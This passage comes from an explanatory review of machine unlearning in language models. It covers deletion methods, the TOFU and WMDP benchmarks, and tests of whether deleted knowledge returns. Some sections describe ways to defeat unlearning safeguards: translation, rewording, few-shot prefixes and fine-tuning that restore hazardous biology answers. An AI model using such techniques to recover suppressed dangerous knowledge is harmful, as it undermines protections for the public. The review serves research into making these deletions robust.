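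Each model then went through three kinds of deletion. Weighted gradient ascent raises the model's error on biology while continuing to train on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. Representation misdirection, or RMU, steers the activations on biology text towards random directions. Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with four to six settings and repeated every run with five random seeds.

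They measured the change in *loss*, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. They compared the models at the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token in a biology article by about a third. The unwanted damage from deletion is the rise in loss on the retain set.

Under weighted gradient ascent, unlearning did about four times less damage to the retain set in the most separated models (those with 60% masking or more) than in the model without masking. The ratio was also about four under RMU, but RMU did very little damage in any model. The model with 20% masking also did as well under RMU as the most separated ones, so the damage did not fall steadily as separation increased. Under weight divergence regularisation, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the standard errors overlapped.

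Adjacent knowledge is a harder test because it is closest to biology and nothing in the deletion process protects it. Under weighted gradient ascent, the most entangled model again lost about four times as much of this knowledge as the most separated ones. Weight divergence regularisation produced the same order, but the error ranges overlapped, and RMU produced no clear order. A developer who wants to remove dangerous biology without harming medicine would care more about these losses than about damage to history or geography.

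The data and deletion methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the difference. But the training differed, and Wybitul and colleagues accept that masking may have changed other properties along with entanglement. One is likely the location of the knowledge, since masking is meant to concentrate a topic in a few weights. The models also fall into two clusters, at or below 40% masking and at or above 60%, so the results are closer to a comparison of two groups than a smooth curve. All six models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment tested only one model at each masking level and one topic to delete. It makes it much more plausible that entanglement causes damage, but it doesn't show that the factor of four would hold for a large model.

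### Facts that a model can work out again

Separating two topics inside a model does not help if the retained facts imply the deleted one. In an example from *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model may lose the fact that a patient named John has diabetes but retain the facts that he needs regular insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes.

Researchers invented 12 people with ten attributes each and wrote two question-and-answer pairs for every attribute, one stating the fact and one logically related to it. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, in different ways and used gradient ascent to delete the stated facts. Deletion worked less well and damaged the model more when it had also learned the related facts. Deleting the related facts as well removed the stated ones more completely.

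Wang and colleagues conclude that the model reconstructed the deleted facts by reasoning. But a model that learned both kinds of pair had more training on the same attribute, so it may simply have learned the fact more firmly, as with the frequent biographies in Krishnan and colleagues' work. Wang and colleagues also argue that related facts produce similar changes in the weights, and they observed that deleting the stated facts weakened the related ones too. Their method relies on this overlap when it pushes the weights further in the direction deletion has already moved them. Inference and shared storage are therefore hard to tell apart in this experiment.

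*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines *deep unlearning* only in terms of inference. A fact is deeply deleted if it cannot be derived from the remaining facts using a stated set of rules. Suppose a developer wants to delete the fact that Anna is Ben's mother from a model that also stores the facts that Clara is Anna's daughter and Ben's full sister. The developer has to remove at least one of those two facts as well. No improvement in method can avoid this extra loss, so the aim is to remove as few additional facts as possible.

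*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats this as a graph problem. It traces the chains of facts from which a model could recover the target, weights them by the model's confidence, and looks for the lowest-weight set of links whose removal breaks every chain. The paper reports that this produces much deeper forgetting than deleting the target alone and preserves the model's general usefulness.

Untraining aims to match a model retrained without the deleted data, so it does not need to break a chain of facts that the retrained model would also contain. Breaking such chains is mainly a problem for developers who want to keep the fact from users.

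### When deletion requires learning

Deletion can require adding something to a model as well as taking something out. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that matching the retrained reference can require a *feature* (a pattern that a model uses for prediction) that the original model never learned.

Their proof uses an artificial dataset in which every example has the label +1 or −1. A model can predict the label from a shortcut, a single number that always has the label's sign. It can also use a combined feature, the product of two other numbers that don't predict the label on their own. This product has the same sign as the label in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues scale the numbers so that the contributions of the two sets cancel exactly. If the forget set is 1% of the data, each retained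 example contributes 0.01 in favour of the combined feature and each example in the forget set contributes 0.99 against it. These cancel because there are 99 retained examples for every one to forget, and $99\times0.01=1\times0.99$.

A small network trained on all the data learns the shortcut and none of the combined feature. Removing the forget set removes the cancellation, so the retrained network learns the combined feature, and with enough training the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This holds no matter how small a share of the data the forget set makes up.

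Dolgova and colleagues then analyse some common deletion methods in this setting. Let $q$ be the forget set's share of the data. With random relabelling, the strength of the shortcut relative to the combined feature tends towards $(1-q)/2q$, which is 49.5 when $q$ is 1%. Adding further training on the retain set does not change this limit. With retraining, the ratio tends to zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining if the shortcut is strong or the starting weights are small.

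The exact cancellation is contrived, so the theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Dolgova and colleagues tested ordinary data by removing 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from an image classifier and comparing eight deletion methods with retraining. Retraining made some features disappear and about as many new ones emerge. Most of the eight methods did well on standard tests, but none came close to matching the retrained model's features on the forget set.

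They also froze all but the last layer of each model and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The retrained models reached 90.3% accuracy, while models that had undergone random relabelling reached 75.5%. Across the methods, models tended to do worse the more of the retrained models' features they lacked. When the researchers restored the missing features to models that had gone through SalUn, the models regained most of the lost accuracy. Adding random features did not have this effect.

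The original model reached 89.7% on the flowers before any deletion, so the methods that did badly must have damaged useful features it already had. They failed to match retraining, but for a different reason than in the theorem, where the feature was absent from the start.

### What ordinary training discards

A deletion method may also need information about the retain set that the model no longer holds, as with the cut-off learner of Radić and colleagues. The same problem arises for a model that stores only the largest number in its training data. The sets {2, 5, 9} and {2, 7, 9} both give 9, but deleting the 9 must give 5 for the first set and 7 for the second. Storing the second-largest number as well would allow one deletion, but not two. To handle any request for up to $m$ deletions, the model would have to keep the $m+1$ largest numbers.

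Radić and colleagues also calculate how much a model must store. They construct a case with $n$ training points among $N$ possible positions, in which the ordinary cut-off carries $\log_2(N/n)$ bits of information about the data. A method that always recovers the retrained cut-off from the model and the forget set, after up to $m$ deletions, needs at least $m$ times as much, provided that $n$ is at least $2m$. Approximate deletion needs less. With $N/n=1{,}024$ and up to 20 deletions, exact recovery needs at least 200 bits, compared with 10 for ordinary training.

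Some standard methods discard even more. Ridge regression fits coefficients to data and pulls them towards zero. If it fits one coefficient per category and every label is +1 or −1, each coefficient is the sum of the category's labels divided by the number of examples in the category plus a constant, say 1. The coefficient is 0 for a category with one label of each kind and for a category with three of each. After one −1 is deleted, the correct coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. Radić and colleagues construct a similar dataset in which every fitted coefficient is zero, although the information needed for future deletions grows with the number of examples. For a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, they show that no useful method of this kind can give a finite guarantee for all datasets, even for one deletion.

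Memorisation makes untraining harder in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues but is necessary here, because the two cases involve different examples. The memorisation score measures how much the model depends on an example in the forget set, whereas Radić and colleagues require information about the examples that stay. A model can depend heavily on the forget set and still hold very little information about the remaining examples.

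An operator who has not kept the retain set can sometimes generate similar data to replace it. Radić and colleagues leave open whether large networks, which memorise much of their training data, store the necessary information in a form that a deletion method could use.

The order of training can also affect deletion. Language models usually train in stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then tried to delete one dataset, which had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, with methods that use only the forget set. Deletion was usually slowest when that dataset had come last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal dataset had come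 first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The effect of deletion on the models' accuracy at school mathematics also varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order.

For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent makes two models with different training orders diverge exponentially, so they cannot both match a single retrained reference. Giving each order its own retrained reference does not remove the problem in the linear case, because the distance between two fixed references stays the same while the distance between the two models keeps growing. Separate references are a stronger objection to the experiments with language models, which lasted only a few steps and were not designed to measure how close each model came to its own reference.

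## Deletion judged by what the model says

Most research on unlearning in language models concerns behavioural deletion, which is judged by the model's outputs. Yoon and colleagues find that in recent evaluations, unlearning usually counts as successful if the model fails to answer questions about the forget set correctly.

Most of the methods that change the weights minimise a sum of two losses:

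$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\,[\ell_{\text{forget}}(y|x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in K}\,[\ell_{\text{retain}}(y|x)].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $S$ the forget set and $K$ the retain set. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x$ with $y$. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, so the methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

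### Pushing an answer's probability down

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss, giving $\ell_{\text{forget}}=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$. Minimising this makes the answer less probable. But the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum at which training would settle.

Gradient ascent also pushes hardest when the model has already forgotten most of the answer. Suppose the answer is a single token with probability $p$. The model computes $p$ from a score for each token, and the push on the answer's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is 99 times larger when $p$ is 0.01 than when $p$ is 0.99. Ordinary training raises $p$, so the push fades as the model learns the answer, but gradient ascent lowers $p$, so the push grows and then stays near its maximum. Because the model uses the same weights for every other prompt, the damage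 spreads to its other answers.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on questions about invented authors from the *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In the smallest task, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth update and then quickly got worse, a decline they call catastrophic collapse. An operator could stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

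*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapsed model. When asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, the model repeated the word "always" over and over, but its standard scores for forgetting were all perfect.

Adding the retain loss gives gradient difference. A variant instead penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retain set. Both help, but the ascent term can still dominate. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used ascent with the variant's penalty to remove biology from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The model's *perplexity*, which rises as it finds ordinary text harder to predict, went from 7.9 to about two billion.

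Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, changes the loss so that the push fades. It comes from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as rejected and leaves out the preferred one:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive setting. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied by a weight,

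$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta+\pi_0(y|x)^\beta}.$$

At the start, the two models are identical and $w$ is 1. With $\beta=1$, $w$ drops to 0.2 when the answer is 1/9 as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is 1/99 as probable. The method therefore does little further training on answers that have already become much less probable.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance still grows, but only with the logarithm of that number. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent and no longer slows the drift.

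Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly brought NPO closer to the retrained reference on the forget set as well. A possible explanation is that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it, so the model writes fluent sentences with the wrong details, as a retrained model would. At a weight of 5, the forgetting got worse again.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NPO weights answers poorly because it measures progress against the original model. For example, two one-token answers with original probabilities of 90% and 1% start with the same weight. When each has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, the weights are equal again, at about 0.18 with $\beta=1$. But the first answer still has a probability of 9%, while the second needed little unlearning to begin with.

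SimNPO drops the original model from the loss. The version in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) is equivalent to

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\gamma}\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is a margin. Dividing by $|y|$ keeps long answers from looking forgotten merely because long sequences have low probabilities. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, the starting weights in the example become 0.95 for the first answer and 0.02 for the second. Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO came closer than NPO to the retrained reference, with the clearest gain on strongly memorised examples.

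### Where the probability goes instead

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so whatever the suppressed answer loses, others gain. Suppose a model is asked which language a certain author writes in. It gives 70% to the sentence in the forget set, "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English". It gives 20% to "She mainly writes in English", 2% to "She mainly writes in Chinese" and 8% to other answers that don't mention English. (The author comes from TOFU, but the percentages are invented.)

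Suppose a deletion method lowers the probability of the first sentence to 1% without changing the relative odds of the others. Their probabilities each grow by a factor of $99/30=3.3$, so the paraphrase rises to 66%, the Chinese answer to 6.6% and the rest to 26.4%. A test for the original sentence shows a fall from 70% to 1%, but the model still answers "English" 67% of the time, compared with 90% before.

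Gradient ascent can favour the paraphrase even more than this. If the answers were single tokens competing for one position, each step would raise a competitor's score in proportion to its current probability. The score of the paraphrase, at 20%, would then rise ten times as much as that of the Chinese answer, at 2%.

Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect and found it in practice. After NPO, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered the same question with "She mainly writes in English". The probability score for the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the model's reply had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20.

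To check whether this was a rare case, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. Another language model judged how close each answer was in meaning to the target. The most probable answers were the closest. Answers from the NPO model scored only slightly below these and well above those of a model retrained without the forget set. During deletion, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most likely alternatives more probable. This effect weakened under gradient ascent when the model later collapsed, but it lasted under NPO.

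Triantafillou and colleagues question whether this is a failure of NPO. Someone who only wants to untrain one sentence has no reason to remove everything that means the same, so on their view Li, Wang and colleagues want concept removal. The distinction is sound, but it is a weaker defence of NPO in this experiment than it might seem. TOFU puts every question about an author into the forget set, so a model retrained without that set has no information about the author. The retrained model might still answer English without it, so the single example is weak evidence. The comparison across many questions is stronger evidence, because the NPO model's answers stayed closer to the deleted ones than the retrained model's did.

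Li, Wang and colleagues propose suppressing the model's own likely alternatives as well. One version spreads the suppression over the target token and the tokens that are currently most probable under the model. Another, called BS-S, samples whole answers that the model gives with high confidence and adds them to the forget set. Both versions made the target and its most likely alternatives less probable together.

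### Refusals, scrambled activations and filters

Refusal training teaches the model to say it doesn't know. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and minimised the ordinary training loss on these pairs and on the retain set. This loss does not directly target the old answer. If the model used to give the right answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 8% of the time, and training moves 95% of the probability to refusals, the two may fall to 4% and 0.4%, with the right answer still ten times as likely as the wrong one.

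Refusals can also spread. Zhang and colleagues observed models that answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions after this kind of training. They accept that this may be tolerable if the developer only wants to prevent undesirable answers, but a retrained model would clearly not behave this way.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the activations at a chosen layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it, at first under the name CUT, to remove hazardous knowledge. Its loss, as Doshi and Stickland describe it, is

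$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in K}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's activations on the text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activations on the same text. The vector $u$ is random but fixed, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are hyperparameters. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless point, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second keeps the activations on other text close to those of the original model.

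RMU needs only text about the topic, not questions or answers, and it does not reduce the probability of any particular sentence. In Doshi and Stickland's biology test, it raised Zephyr's perplexity only from 7.9 to 10.3. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU disturbs activations regardless of which features are also used for harmless text. This matters most when the hazardous topic overlaps with an ordinary one.

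A filter checks the user's prompt, the model's draft answer or both, and returns a refusal if it finds forbidden material. Other methods of this type add an instruction to the prompt or block certain tokens as the model writes. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the model needs no further training, though a filter may itself be a trained classifier. An operator can change a filter in minutes and apply it to only some users.

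### What four benchmarks measure

TOFU is the closest of the four to a test of untraining. GPT-4 generated 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set and then try to delete 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The retrained reference also takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning the base model again on the remaining authors.

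The main measure is the *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the right answer and let $A$ be a set of five wrong answers in the same style. Then

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2 and the model evidently knows the fact. A model with no preference would have a ratio near 1. The paraphrase in the denominator guards against a model that has lost only the exact wording. A refusal doesn't help much either, because the ratio compares fixed answers whether or not the model would choose to give them.

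TOFU uses a statistical test to check whether the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models come from the same distribution. The p-value is called the *forget quality*, and researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as success. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. When the model is supposed to forget two authors, the test uses only 40 questions, so it can easily miss a real difference. Yoon and colleagues also point out that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and only check whether the unlearned model reproduces the answers.

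MUSE covers news articles and books, and it includes a retrained model. It compares the unlearned model with the retrained one on one criterion, privacy leakage, by running membership inference attacks on both. For memorised passages and facts, it measures word overlap with the original text, and a lower score is better. Triantafillou and colleagues doubt that every deletion should satisfy all of MUSE's criteria. For instance, a publisher may care mainly about copied passages, and much less about whether someone can tell that an article was in the training data.

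RWKU tests the removal of real-world knowledge. It has no retrained reference model, but it tests for the same knowledge in many ways, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and prompts designed to trick the model. According to Yoon and colleagues, it measures how well suppression holds up against varied prompts.

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it has no retrained reference either. Because publishing dangerous questions would be risky, Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. They expect a model with a low score to lack the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

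A model that refuses to answer can score very well on tests that don't compare it with a model retrained without the deleted data. "I can't help with that" shares almost no words with a passage from a novel, and it is not a correct answer to a question about viruses. Tests of general ability detect a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only on the forbidden topic. Comparing the refusing model with a retrained one reveals the refusal, because the retrained model would attempt an answer and sometimes get part of it right.

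WMDP results can reveal refusals even without a reference. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses without any relevant knowledge should get about 25%. In Doshi and Stickland's tests, a version of Zephyr unlearned with a method based on gradient ascent got only 18.5% of the biology questions right. It was right on 68.9% of the questions it answered, against 66.5% for the original model. These figures imply that it answered about a quarter of all the biology questions. It may have answered the ones it was most likely to get right, so 68.9% could overstate how much biology it retained, but a model that had lost its biology could not have scored that high.

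### Recent scores

In 2025 Li, Wang and colleagues ran the main methods, each with a retain term, on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. The table gives results from TOFU and WMDP. The TOFU figures are for deleting 20 authors from Llama 3.1 8B, and "Forgetting" combines four measures of how little the model remembers. The WMDP figures are the percentages of questions Zephyr-7B answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%. MMLU is an exam on many subjects.

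| Model | TOFU forgetting | TOFU utility | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.73 | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| Retrained reference | 0.57 | 0.75 | none | none | none |
| Gradient difference | 0.45 | 0.55 | 27% | 28% | 43% |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| SimNPO | 0.18 | 0.72 | 27% | 31% | 44% |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.72 | 29% | 27% | 55% |
| BS-S | 0.58 | 0.71 | 26% | 27% | 54% |

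Among the older methods, RMU did best on hazardous knowledge. All of them brought the biology score close to guessing, but gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO lowered the model's MMLU score by about 14 or 15 points, while RMU lowered it by 3. On TOFU, NPO and RMU were nearly equal with this model. With a smaller, three-billion-parameter Llama, NPO produced considerably more forgetting than RMU (0.58 against 0.44) but also a greater loss of utility. A developer may therefore choose a different method for deleting invented biographies than for deleting knowledge of virology.

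Li, Wang and colleagues found that SimNPO did poorly on TOFU, which is hard to reconcile with the good results Fan and colleagues reported. Fan's group judged it by forget quality, and Li and Wang's group used a different combination of measures, so the ranking of methods is not settled.

For untraining, the target forgetting score is the retrained reference's 0.57, which NPO matched exactly, although Li, Wang and colleagues treat a higher score as better. NPO also matched the reference with the one-billion-parameter model (both scored 0.58), yet that model's answers stayed too close in meaning to the deleted ones. So even a combined score that includes paraphrases can miss this kind of leakage. Smaller deletions were not easier. When the task was to delete only two authors from the 8-billion-parameter model, the best method scored 0.37, against 0.53 for the reference.

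Scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Maini and colleagues found that none of the first four methods they tested on TOFU worked satisfactorily. A few months later, Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO with a retain term was the first method to delete half of the benchmark's fictional authors with reasonable success.

### When control over the output is enough

The case for behavioural deletion is strongest when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users can only send prompts, and the company wants only to stop the model from disclosing something. The model's internals then matter only if they affect an answer.

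The methods also take little compute and are flexible. Doshi and Stickland ran RMU on models of seven and eight billion parameters in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The company can add filters before and after the model, watch for suspicious prompts and repair weaknesses as people find them. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals, which requires the company to keep a copy that still has the knowledge. They also argue that unlearning strengthens ordinary refusals, because a user who gets past a refusal would find a model that lacks the knowledge.

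Whether the model lacks the knowledge has to be tested. Behavioural deletion is not enough if asking in other ways gets more correct answers than a model without the knowledge could give. Doshi and Stickland translated the questions, reworded them, or put five solved questions on an unrelated subject before them. After the method based on gradient ascent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 3% of the WMDP biology questions right. When they translated the questions into Hindi, it got 37.4% right, well above guessing.

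Some of the recoveries they report are less informative. Their largest relative gain, 1,750%, came from accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rising from 1% to 17.8%, which is still below guessing, although the model was as accurate as the original on the questions it answered. After RMU, the best attack raised Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology from 14.6% to 29.3%, only slightly above guessing. On their broader biology test, though, five solved legal questions raised the accuracy of a Llama model treated with RMU from 13.6% to 37.6%. Developers should therefore report accuracy on answered questions as well as total accuracy, and compare both with guessing.

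If a secret appears in 1% of a model's answers to a prompt, a user who sends that prompt a hundred times has a 63% chance of seeing it. A test that checks only the most likely answer to each question would miss this, so a developer needs to sample many answers and check them for meaning as well as wording.

The case for judging deletion by a model's outputs depends on users having no other access to the model. It fails if the weights leak or the company lets customers fine-tune the model, since further training often brings suppressed material back. It also fails when the company is obliged to remove someone's data, not just keep it from users.

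## Deletion that must survive further training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can train the model further, and the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply. If someone later discovers that a deletion was shallow, the developer can fix the next release but not the copies people already have. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has part of the same problem, even if its customers aren't trying to recover anything, because training on harmless data sometimes brings deleted material back.

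*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove refusals and undo unlearning in open-weight models. It proposes TAR, a method meant to make safeguards last through thousands of fine-tuning steps.

### The relearning test

A relearning test trains an unlearned model further and measures how much of the deleted material returns, and how fast. The difficulty is making sure that the extra training doesn't simply teach the material again. If a tester trains a model on the sentence "The World Health Organization dates from 1948" and then asks for the year, a correct answer doesn't show whether the fact was still in the model before that training.

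Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solve this by randomly dividing the deleted facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The deletion method has to remove both. The tester then trains the model on $T$ and asks questions only about $V$. The facts must be independent, so that knowing those in $T$ doesn't help the model guess those in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ rises a lot, the information must still have been in the weights, and training on $T$ must have undone whatever was hiding it.

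They also give a formal definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, for instance whether the organisation dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $\theta$ be the weights after training. A deletion method $U$ removes the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after deletion would differ only by the chance variation of training. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Since no one can calculate $I$ for a large network, accuracy on $V$ serves as a substitute. High accuracy means the information is present. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of removal, because some other way of recovering the facts might have worked.

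Abilities cannot be split up this way, because training on any multiplication problems also helps with the ones the tester held out. The test must therefore compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference model that never learned the ability. In an invented example, the unlearned model reaches 60% accuracy after 100 steps of training. If the reference reaches 58% after the same 100 steps, the unlearned model had almost no head start. If the reference reaches 20%, the unlearned model still held much of the ability. As Deeb and Roger point out, the number of steps alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. A method that only makes a model slow to train would look robust even if it removed nothing.

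Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turn this comparison into a standard for robust deletion:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_V\big(A'(f_U,B)\big)\le\mathrm{Acc}_V\big(A'(f_R,B)\big).$$

Here $f_U$ is the unlearned model, $f_R$ is the retrained reference, $A'$ is the further training and $B$ is the set of examples it uses. After both models receive the same further training, the unlearned model should do no better than the reference on the held-out part of the forget set. The outcome depends on the training settings, so careful studies try several and report the highest recovery.

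### How much came back

Deeb and Roger ran their test on Llama 3 8B with three collections of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. They trained on 628 questions from each collection and held out 157. The deletion methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on material to keep by no more than 5%. They ran the methods on plain sentences but tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed by suppressing one format.

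Their main measure is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}.$$

The original model gets the same extra training, so gains from practicing the question format do not count as recovery. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three collections, which means the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

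The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge the model regained. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean the unlearned model scored 57.2%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have regained 32.2 of the 40 points that reflect knowledge, or about 80%. With so few questions, the accuracies are also uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points, but neither this nor the effect of guessing changes the conclusion.

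Even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, training on some of the deleted dates restored high accuracy on the others. They also built a model in which they could be sure the knowledge was hidden. They taught it invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then ran deletion using only the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy on the deleted birthdays fell to 35%, and training on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. This answers the worry that the test might detect only a general suppression of birthdays and miss a model that suppresses particular people's.

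The test could still give a false result if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Exposing some facts might then do nothing to expose the others, so they would appear to have been removed.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning look easier to delete

The results were much better for a fourth collection, random names with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same training on $T$. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate of about 35% is close to no recovery.

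Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which a deletion method can easily reverse. They tested only one collection of facts taught by fine-tuning and leave the question open. Repetition may also matter. A famous date appears in many pretraining documents, and Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts are harder to delete thoroughly.

The TOFU benchmark tests deletion of facts about fictional authors that a model learned through fine-tuning. A method could delete these facts robustly and still fail to delete virology knowledge that the model learned in pretraining. TOFU is a better guide for a company that fine-tuned a model on customer records and now has to delete some of them.

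### Recovery from harmless training

Siddiqui and colleagues found that deleted examples can come back even when the further training includes none of them. They studied untraining in image classifiers small enough that they could compute the retrained reference. Their forget set was 500 atypical photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, and the reference classified slightly under half of them correctly.

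After deletion with SCRUB, random relabelling or circuit breakers (a method that alters activations, as RMU does), accuracy on the forget set was close to the reference model's, so by that measure the deletions had worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned models and the reference model on the retain set alone. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the forget set had risen to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but was still just under 50% in the reference model.

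The test had to use atypical photographs because the reference is almost always right about ordinary ones, which leaves no gap for relearning to reveal. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with photographs the model had never trained on. Training again on familiar data seems to help the model recover the deleted examples it once learned alongside that data, which is a concern wherever customers fine-tune a model on text much like its original training data.

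### Recovery from rounding

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited set of values. People do this routinely to run large models on smaller computers. Quantisation could undo a deletion because rounding erases small differences. Suppose a weight was 0.52 in the original model and deletion moved it to 0.49. Both values become 0.5 when rounded to one decimal place, so the rounded weight is the same as if the deletion had never happened.

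Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding the weights of language models restored deleted knowledge. They suggest this happens because unlearning changes each weight of a very large model only slightly. In their own image classifiers, accuracy on the forget set hardly changed as they reduced the precision, until the whole model broke down at around 8 bits. Yet most of the same classifiers fully regained their accuracy on the forget set when trained on the retain set, so resistance to rounding is poor evidence that a deletion will survive further training.

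Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, measured the effect of rounding on Llama 3.1 8B, using the average probability per token that the model gave to correct answers about biological hazards. This was 16.0% for the original model and 13.7% after NPO. Rounding to 4 bits changed these to 14.7% and 14.0%, narrowing the gap from 2.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Because the gap was small to begin with, this result is little evidence of how rounding would affect a large deletion. With their own method, also called RepSelect, the probability was 2.0% before rounding and 1.9% after. A deletion can evidently survive rounding, and the worked example suggests that whether it does depends on how far the weights moved compared with the rounding step.

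### Moving the weights far from where they started

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the methods whose deletions came undone had barely moved the weights. They measured this in two ways. One is the ordinary distance $\lVert\theta_U-\theta_0\rVert_2$ between the weights after deletion, $\theta_U$, and the original weights, $\theta_0$. The other is to mix the two models, using the weights

$$(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_U$$

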